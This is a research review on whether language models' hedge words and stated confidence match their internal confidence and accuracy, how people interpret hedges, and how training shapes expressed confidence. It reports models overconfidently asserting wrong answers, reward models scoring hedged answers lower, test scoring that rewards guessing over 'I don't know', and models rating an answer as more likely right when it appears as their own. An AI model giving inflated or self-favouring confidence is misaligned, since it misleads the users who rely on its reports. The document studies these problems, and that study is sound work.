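| In-domain error (ID-MAE) | A marker's MIC with the confidence of new sentences from the same question set | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Cross-domain error (CD-MAE) | A marker's MIC with the confidence of sentences from a different question set | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation of a marker (M-AvgCV) | The MIC values of one marker across question sets | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation among markers (D-AvgCV) | The MIC values of different markers within one question set | 0.08 to 0.29 |
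| Rank correlation (MRC) | The order of the markers in two question sets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation with accuracy (MAC) | A marker's MIC with the model's accuracy, across question sets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation with faithfulness (MCC) | A marker's MIC with how faithful the hedges are when read as people read them, across question sets | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The two errors are average distances on the 0-to-1 confidence scale. If "probably" has an MIC of 0.7 and appears in two new sentences with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, the distances are 0.2 and 0.3, and the error is 0.25. The two measures of variation are each a standard deviation divided by a mean. Low variation is desirable for a single marker, because it means that "probably" goes with about the same confidence whatever the subject, but it is a fault among different markers, because "probably" and "possibly" then go with about the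 same confidence.

Every model had a larger error on a different question set than on the same one. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what "probably" means in its answers about one subject would interpret the word much less accurately in its answers about another. The correlation with accuracy helps explain this. It was 0.6 or more in about half of the models, so a given marker tended to accompany higher confidence on easy question sets than on hard ones.

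Stability can also be of little value. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of any model, 0.08 and 0.12, but it also tied for the lowest variation among markers, 0.08, and had the lowest rank correlation, 0.32. If its markers had an average MIC of 0.8, a variation of 0.08 would correspond to a standard deviation of only 0.06. Its hedges were probably easy to predict mainly because it used them all at nearly the same confidence. Within a model family, larger models generally had smaller errors, but their markers also differed less from one another.

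The rank correlation was at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models, so most models seemed to keep their markers in roughly the same order from one subject to the next. But much of this correlation came from sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. In most models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a much better indication of the model's confidence than which hedge it contains.

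Liu and Cohan also told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that such prompts make hedges, as people interpret them, match a model's confidence more closely. In all four models, however, the markers became harder to tell apart by internal confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation among markers fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

The study covers short answers with one marker per sentence, so it doesn't show how models hedge in long explanations. The instruction to hedge may also have produced hedges the models would not otherwise have written.

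### How hedges compare with other measures of confidence

Researchers can also test whether hedges match a model's accuracy rather than its internal confidence. Terranova and her co-authors applied this test to four kinds of confidence in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers scored the hedges by finding the most similar expressions among those that native speakers had rated.

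Token probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by agreement among repeated answers, hedge words and stated percentages. In some models, hedges were almost as well calibrated as the internal measures. The stated percentages were often multiples of five, and some were below 25%, which makes little sense for an answer chosen from four options.

English had the lowest average calibration error, though its lead over French was not statistically significant. Models were also more accurate in English, which tends to reduce calibration error. When the researchers held accuracy constant, calibration still differed between languages. These differences were smaller for token probabilities and repeated answers than for hedges and percentages. A model's hedges may therefore be less reliable in languages other than English, even where its internal confidence is nearly as well calibrated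 as in English.

The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options. They asked five tuned models 500 questions per language and used the average probability of the answer's tokens as internal confidence. Internal confidence had a calibration error of 0.537, against 0.490 for hedges. Only about a quarter of the answers were right. Neither measure is usable, since both were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.554 and 0.564.

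Prompting a model to hedge also affects how well its hedges match its accuracy. Tao and his co-authors gave models SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The table shows five of the models, all from 2025.

| Model | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge |
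|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The instruction improved AUROC greatly for Claude Sonnet 4 and hardly at all for GPT-5. Some of the improvement may come from refusals, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence. A model can raise its score by declining questions it would have got wrong, even if its hedges carry no information.

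These results and the 2024 finding that prompts did not help can both be right. The 2024 study compared hedges with the agreement among repeated answers, while Tao's group compared them with accuracy. A prompt could lead a model to write "I think" on obscure topics, where it is often wrong. This would improve its AUROC without showing that it hedges on the particular answers it would change if asked again. Tao's group also used newer models and a different way of scoring hedges.

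Since users rarely ask for hedges, Tao and his colleagues also trained a model to hedge unprompted. They asked Qwen3-8B each of 200 questions ten times, measured how much the meanings of its answers varied, and sorted the questions into five levels of certainty. They then paired each question with 40 sentences that larger models had written at the matching level, and trained Qwen3-8B on the 8,000 pairs.

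On NQ-Open, an easier set of questions not used in training, the model's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. The gains were smaller on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58 and the calibration error fell from 0.78 to 0.76. Telling the untrained model to hedge worked better on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.66 and an error of 0.72. The training made unprompted hedges more informative, but the test doesn't show whether the model learned to express its own confidence or to recognise difficult kinds of question.

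### Whether internal confidence is a fair standard

When a model's hedges don't match its token probabilities, the probabilities might be inaccurate. Zhang's group accept this possibility and do not treat token probability as the true level of uncertainty. They describe their study as a comparison of two imperfect signals.

When the answer is a sentence instead of a single letter, the average token probability also reflects the choice of wording, which is probably why it no longer ranked first in the free-form test by Terranova and colleagues. The probabilities can also shift when a researcher asks about confidence. In the multiple-choice tests by Terranova's group, the calibration error of the answer letter's probability was 0.11 when the models gave only the letter, and 0.28 when the prompt contained five examples with hedges and asked for a hedge as well. Zhang and her co-authors found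 a much smaller effect. Asking for a score lowered the average probability in base models from 0.62 to between 0.57 and 0.60, and made no significant difference in tuned models. It is safest to measure internal confidence under the same prompt that produced the hedge.

Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording if researchers group the answers by meaning. It also measures whether the model would change its answer, which a user can understand. By this standard, the match looks better for some tasks. Zhang's group drew five answers to each question and compared the spread of their meanings with the average stated score. On the quiz questions in TriviaQA, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 among ten tuned Llama and Mistral models, and tuning had raised it in nine of the ten. On questions about a passage of text, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.25, so the choice of task matters at least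 as much as the choice of standard.

Sampling five answers gives only a coarse estimate of confidence, and the second model that judges whether the answers agree or contradict each other sometimes makes mistakes. Sampling also measures how the model behaves over many runs, while a hedge has to come from a single run. Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging is possible in principle because it depends only on the model's internal state, not on knowing the truth. The training experiment by Tao's group gives this some support, but the inconsistent markers in Liu and Cohan's study show that current models are far from hedging faithfully.

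Studies of people have no measure of internal confidence comparable to a model's token probabilities. Krahmer and Swerts compared speakers' delays and fillers with the speakers' own confidence ratings, so their measure of confidence was also a report from the speaker. Asking a person the same question ten times would not help, because they would remember their first answer. The weak correlation between a model's stated confidence scores and its token probabilities therefore can't be compared directly with the relation between a person's "um" and the confidence that person reports.

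Even perfectly faithful hedges would identify only some errors, because internal confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Yona and colleagues simulate a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has well-calibrated confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining every question below a confidence threshold, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range in the studies they reviewed, it would still withhold about 28%. The loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. They conclude that a model should usually hedge uncertain answers rather than withhold them, which keeps the right answers available but leaves the user to check them.

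### Missing caveats in deployed chatbots

People outside the company that makes a chatbot usually can't see its token probabilities, but they can ask it the same question repeatedly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did this daily with leading chatbots for ten weeks in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff reviewed the answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time. Another, transparency, included whether it communicated uncertainty.

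Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive topics, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial that found dozens of major errors when chatbots assessed false claims.

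Asking the same question every day resembles the sampling method, but a changed answer is harder to interpret because the developer may have updated the chatbot between Sunday and Monday, or the facts may have changed. Some of the missing caveats were also unrelated to internal confidence. A chatbot that describes the English rules as if they applied everywhere might give the same answer in every run. To correct the mistake, it would need to add "in England" rather than "probably".

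## What hedge words mean to people and to models, and how users act on them

A chatbot that adds "in England" to an answer limits its claim without expressing doubt. Many of the hedges people use also serve purposes other than expressing doubt. In a 1973 paper on fuzzy concepts, the linguist George Lakoff discussed expressions such as "sort of", which place something at the edge of a category. Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" may know a lot about penguins and mean only that they are unusual birds.

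### Why people hedge

People also hedge to be polite. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is gentler than "You misunderstood this paragraph", even if the speaker has no doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a research review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), reports that people hedge more when talking to someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, and when discussing serious consequences, such as those of a poor financial decision.

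A hedge can also protect the speaker from blame. "I'm sure the deadline is tomorrow" commits the speaker more than "I think the deadline is tomorrow", and invites more criticism if the deadline was today. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. Trust in speakers who had hedged lasted longer.

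Listeners allow for a speaker's motives for hedging. In one study, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. They presumably expected the speaker to soften bad news.

Even a percentage can be a hedge. Speakers often round to multiples of five, so listeners usually treat "a 65% chance" as approximate and "a 52% chance" as exact. A model that writes "52%" may seem to have a precise basis for the figure when it has none.

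### Which of these uses models imitate

Models learned to hedge from text written by people with reputations to protect, though they have none themselves. Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate some human habits of expressing uncertainty, because users will interpret a chatbot's hedges much as they interpret a person's. They call this anthropomimetic uncertainty. The main habit they find missing in models is using hedges consistently. People differ in what they mean by "probably", but each person tends to use the word in much the same way from one conversation to the next.

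To test how much a model's hedging depends on its audience, one study put 250 quiz questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect trying to allay an interrogator's suspicions. When the prompt set no role, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. In strict hierarchies, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The extra hedges came from the social setting, since the questions were the same in every role.

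The researchers then checked whether the hedges matched the models' accuracy. They used a measure called Yule's Y, which compares hedges with strengtheners, expressions such as "I'm sure" that make a claim firmer. In its standard form it is

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for answers with a hedge. If a model strengthens 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and hedges 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones, Y is (40 − 10)/(40 + 10), or 0.6. Across models and roles, scores ranged from perfect to negative. A negative score means that the model tended to hedge right answers and strengthen wrong ones. The calibration error of stated percentages reached 0.44.

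These results show that models can imitate deference, but they probably exaggerate its effect in ordinary conversations, because the prompts told the models to play roles. A model playing a suspect might reasonably bluff. No people answered the same questions in the same roles, so the study also can't show whether people's hedges would have remained more accurate than the models'.

Models' hedges probably also depend on how common each expression is in written text. Ulmer's group found that expressions that were frequent in collections of news, books and online comments also tended to be frequent in the models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53, though the researchers don't know whether the models had trained on those collections. The result may help explain Liu and Cohan's finding that a model's "probably" went with different levels of internal confidence in different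 subjects.

### What percentage a hedge stands for

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) measured the probabilities people assign to hedges. They showed 94 people sentences such as "Catherine believes it's somewhat likely that the defendant will be found guilty" and asked for the probability from Catherine's point of view, in steps of five percentage points. The sentences were about things participants could not know, such as whether someone's boss had two pets, so that their own knowledge would not influence their answers. Each person rated 14 expressions twice.

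People broadly agreed on the order of the expressions but much less on the numbers they assigned to them. On average, the most popular number for an expression accounted for only 27.6% of the responses. Belém and colleagues scored each answer by the share of human responses that matched it. Individual people averaged 17.6%, GPT-4 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%, so these two models were closer to the consensus than a typical person. A small model, OLMo 7B, averaged only 11.1%. In the published paper, Belém and colleagues conclude that seven of the ten models interpreted the expressions in a human-like way.

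The models did worse when they had their own information about a statement. A second test used plainly true or false statements, such as ones naming Peru's capital. The right answer depended only on how sure the speaker was, but the six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People's answers changed much less.

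This error can change a hedge when a model summarises someone else's work. The researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages in which scientists called a conclusion "probable". For the passage about human activity causing climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the passage linking early vaccination to autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. The second headline may be better for public health, but neither accurately reports how sure the scientists in the passages were.

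*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found larger differences between people and models. The study compared models' answers with those of 123 people surveyed, and GPT-4's differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17 expressions. The table gives the difference between the median human and GPT-4 answers for eight expressions.

| Expression | Gap between people and GPT-4 (percentage points) |
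|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0 |
| Highly likely | 0 |
| About even | 0 |
| Probable | 10 |
| Unlikely | 10 |
| Little chance | 10 |
| We doubt | 10 |
| Likely | 15 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 differed from people as a group, while Belém and colleagues compared GPT-4's difference from people with how much people differ from one another. In the Belém study, GPT-4's average for an expression was typically 4.6 points from the human average, while an individual person's was 8.9 points away. A 10-point gap can therefore be statistically significant and still be about as large as the gap between what two people mean by "probable".

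An article by Kejriwal in Fortune (2026) and Stuff brought the study by Tang's group wider attention in February 2026. Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean an 80% probability while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. Kejriwal also writes that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made a model's estimates more rigid. The 2024 version of the paper gives little support for this. The only difference it highlights in direct comparisons was for "probably" in GPT-4, where the two medians were identical and the difference was not significant at the usual threshold.

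Changing the language had a clearer effect. GPT-4's median for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts, and its median for "we doubt" differed by 40. Translation may explain part of the second gap, because a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

Some of these differences persist in newer models. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on 11 expressions of probability, then compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models' numbers agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to be higher for the other expressions. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. Human answers for "possible" cluster near zero and near 50%,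 so few people mean 37% by it. The models' answers may simply reflect the higher of the two meanings.

The numbers people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85, although the two words seem to be opposites, while models' numbers add up to about 96. Models therefore use the pair more symmetrically than people do, which can mislead a human reader. If a model writes that a side effect is "unlikely", the number it assigns to that word may be higher than the reader's. There was weak evidence that models' numbers exceed people's by more for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. The average difference was 2.1 points, and it was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

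### Turning a probability into words

The warning about side effects assumes that a model uses the same scale to choose words as to interpret them. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving a model a number, asking for a matching phrase, and then asking in a separate query what number the phrase meant. A model that answered 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7, so even its own interpretations of its phrases were of little use for recovering the original numbers. Some error is unavoidable because models use far fewer phrases than there are numbers.

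A chatbot may have to explain a forecast made by another program. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, simulated this with 100 predictions, each a list of 100 sampled probabilities. Nine models each chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", for how likely the event was, and another for how certain the prediction was. The settings ranged from cancer and floods to restaurant recommendations.

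The models usually chose the same phrase when the researchers repeated a prompt, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. A model might call a lower probability "likely" and a higher one "unlikely". The models were considerably worse at choosing phrases for certainty than for likelihood. Giving them the summary figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, made the setting matter less but did not solve the problem. The difficulty therefore seems to be at least partly in choosing the words.

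The study measures "calibration" by whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, which is not the usual meaning. A model that always called 60% "very likely" and 90% "virtually certain" could therefore score well while misleading most readers. The score also penalises a model for leaving some phrases unused. Most of the nine models were small, and the certainty task was hard to judge from the numbers. For an event with a likelihood near 50%, the sampled probabilities had a standard deviation of about 7 points in the least certain predictions and under 2 in the most certain. People might also disagree about which of these spreads to call "completely uncertain".

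### How users respond to a hedge

Users tend to trust a model's answer too much by default. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, which found that people systematically overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. Ulmer's group notes that people in that study also had trouble identifying wrong answers.

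The wording of an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

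Adding "pretty" to "I'm sure" lowered reliance by 36 points. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The difference between "maybe" and "certain" is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

Relying less on a model helps only if people stop relying on its wrong answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. Three other groups saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions, and they could also consult any other source. Half the replies contained a first-person hedge for one of these three groups ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and an impersonal hedge for another ("There is uncertainty, but it seems"). The third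 saw no hedges.

People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers, agreed with them less often, and gave more correct answers themselves than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy is surprising, because the researchers placed the hedges at random and a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People must have rejected wrong replies more often than right ones. Each question had two possible answers and the system was right half the time, so disagreeing more often with all hedged replies, right or wrong, would have lost as many correct answers as it gained. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues also suggests that people were selective. The hedges probably prompted some people to check other sources, so they might help less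 where checking is impossible.

A much larger experiment found only small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half the versions contained an error, such as a starting dose of 500 mg for a blood-pressure drug instead of 100 mg. Some versions showed confidence as a label, a percentage or a prominent speech bubble, while others cited sources, with or without wording that expressed confidence. A control version had none of these.

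On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of replies marked as high-confidence at 3.77 and of those marked as low-confidence at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference between right replies (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62) was about the same. Users could barely tell which replies were right, so even a weak signal of confidence influenced them as much as the content did.

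Once the researchers told participants whether the reply was correct, the kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. Trust had fallen further from its starting point among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points on average) than among those who had seen low confidence (by 0.41). People may judge an error more harshly when the system presented the answer as reliable.

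Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap between these results and the earlier ones. Kim's participants answered eight questions and saw replies with and without hedges, so a hedge stood out. Warren's participants saw only one reply and had nothing to compare it with, as the researchers acknowledge. Warren's participants also only rated the reply, while Kim's had to decide on an answer and could look for evidence. The wording is a less likely explanation, because Warren's group found no significant evidence that the format changed how high or low confidence affected perceived accuracy.

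People's different ideas of what "confidence" means may also have weakened the effect. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took 85% confidence to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

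### How AI answers affect people's own "I don't know"

Access to AI answers can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from a model that was almost always wrong on these questions. The table shows how often people declined.

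| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: recorded answers, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
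| 4: AI answer shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some people with AI must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, people without money at stake rated their confidence at an average of 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

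When money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing by declining. This made them slightly more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for the AI's answer to 4.5 of the six questions on average, instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. In the second, people with AI were right 17% of the time when money was at stake and hardly ever declined, for an average loss of about 6 cents per question.

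Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice this bad can't be sensible delegation. But the participants did not know how bad it was, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects might reasonably expect good answers about films. The experiments show that people did not notice when questions were beyond the AI's ability, but not that people with a reliable system would be wrong to stop saying "I don't know", a case the researchers acknowledge they did not test. The count also treated a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so it measures how often people declined to answer, not how often they hedged.

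These results can be consistent with Kim's, in which people became more cautious, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kim's group compared AI replies with and without hedges, while Marcoccia's group compared having AI answers with having none. A hedge could make people more careful with an AI answer and still leave them much less likely to say "I don't know" than they would be without AI. The film experiments didn't vary whether the AI hedged, so they can't show how much a hedge would have helped.

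Developers can also have the model decline to answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. They told participants that the second AI advised selectively, but they had it withhold advice at random. The advice was equally good in both versions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because weighing the advice against their own judgment was less tiring. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less of it, even though all the advice was sound.

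## How training changes the confidence a model expresses

In the finance experiment, the AI withheld advice at random. A more useful model would decline or hedge mainly when it was likely to be wrong, and whether a model does this depends largely on what its training rewards. Training on text prediction tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities. Later training stages usually raise the model's accuracy but often raise its confidence even more.

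### Text prediction

Training on text prediction penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in a document. Suppose that 60% of documents continue a certain sentence with "1912" and 40% with "1913". The model's average penalty is lowest, at 0.67 (using natural logarithms), when it gives "1912" a probability of exactly 0.6. If it gives "1912" a probability of 0.9, the average penalty rises to 0.98.

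In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this property to explain why base models are often well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match their accuracy. If scaling a group of probabilities up or down would lower the penalty, training is not yet complete. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was better calibrated than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

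A calibrated base model still makes many errors. It completes the words "Adam Kalai was born on" with a date, because the documents it was trained on do. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, and no classifier can recognise a true birthday when the dates follow no pattern. The result doesn't apply to a model that says "I don't know" whenever a question is unfamiliar, so later training could in principle remove these errors.

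### Why a test can reward guessing

Developers compare versions of a model by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. If a guess has a probability $p$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score for guessing is

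$$p - (1-p)L$$

The expected score for a guess is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. The test should set the penalty at $L = t/(1-t)$ to make guessing worthwhile only when $p$ is above a chosen threshold $t$. The table shows the expected score for a guess under four penalties. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
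|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Guess only if the chance is above** | **0%** | **50%** | **75%** | **90%** |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding penalties for wrong answers and stating the confidence threshold in each question, so that a model can guess freely on one test and hold back on another. Their argument shows that developers have an incentive to keep models guessing, but not how much this incentive has affected any particular model.

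The incentive also better explains why a model doesn't say "I don't know" than why it doesn't hedge. A grader who only checks the year would usually accept "probably 1912", so hedging doesn't change the score on such a test. Human preferences are a more likely reason for the lack of hedges.

### How preference judgments discourage hedges

Many developers have people compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the assistant will learn to hedge less.

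In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers to multiple-choice questions contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty. When the researchers asked for such expressions or for step-by-step reasoning, 20% of the answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed uncertainty. The models were right in 53% of the answers they marked as certain and 32% of those they marked as uncertain, where guessing would give 25%. The hedges were somewhat informative, but the models were often overconfident.

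The researchers compared models from different stages of training to find where this pattern began. The base models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and so did a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned only on example answers. The versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often.

The researchers also gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for those expressing certainty and −1.86 for those expressing uncertainty. The difference was much smaller in the human judgments used to train such models, where expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. People may have rejected some hedged answers because they were less accurate or less complete, so the counts alone don't prove that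 people dislike hedging.

When a model stops hedging, users can take its answers as certain. In the same study, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. Other participants played 50 rounds of a quiz with an AI helper. When the helper was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, people made good decisions 86% of the time in later rounds, after its expressed confidence had become accurate again. When it had instead hedged on five right answers, the later figure was 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference suggests that early overconfidence harms later decisions more than early caution does.

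### Base and tuned versions of the same model

Developers often publish a base model alongside its tuned version, so researchers can compare the two. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compares three such pairs on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning made the token probabilities less well calibrated in all nine comparisons. The models' stated numerical confidence rose in all nine, but its calibration improved in six. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how higher confidence can improve or worsen calibration.

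| Questions | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Base | 82% | 49% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| School science | Tuned | 82% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Common sense | Base | 71% | 47% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Common sense | Tuned | 76% | 91% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Academic subjects | Base | 64% | 48% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
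| Academic subjects | Tuned | 68% | 92% | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The base model's average stated confidence was just under 50% on all three question sets, and the tuned model's was just over 90%. The higher figure is closer to the model's accuracy on easy questions and further from it on hard ones. Tuning improved calibration on two of the sets, although neither version's average tracked how hard the questions were.

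Terranova and colleagues also found that tuning improved calibration for confidence expressed in words or percentages. But in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pairs of base and tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and found that the tuned models were less well calibrated, whether the researchers used token probabilities or asked for confidence directly.

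Much of the conflict probably comes from which answers the models rated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in each of the four options to a question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The other two groups asked only about the answer the model had chosen. Suppose a tuned model always gives 90% confidence and a base model always gives 50%. If 80% of their chosen answers are right, the tuned model has the smaller calibration error, 0.10 against 0.30. If they rate all four options, only 25% of which are right, the tuned model's error is 0.65 and the base model's is 0.25.

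The studies agree that tuning makes token probabilities less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 0.06 for base models and 0.19 for tuned models that received the question as plain text. The error was 0.22 when the tuned models received the question in their usual chat format, which marks who is speaking. Most of the increase therefore came from tuning itself, although tuning also raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

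### The same answer shown as the model's own or the user's

The chat format had a larger effect when the researchers asked a model to judge an answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They then measured in three ways how confident the model was that the answer was right: the probability it gave the token "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage it stated, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

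| Measure | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 | 8 |
| Stated percentage | 18 | 11 |
| Choice of phrase | 27 | 22 |

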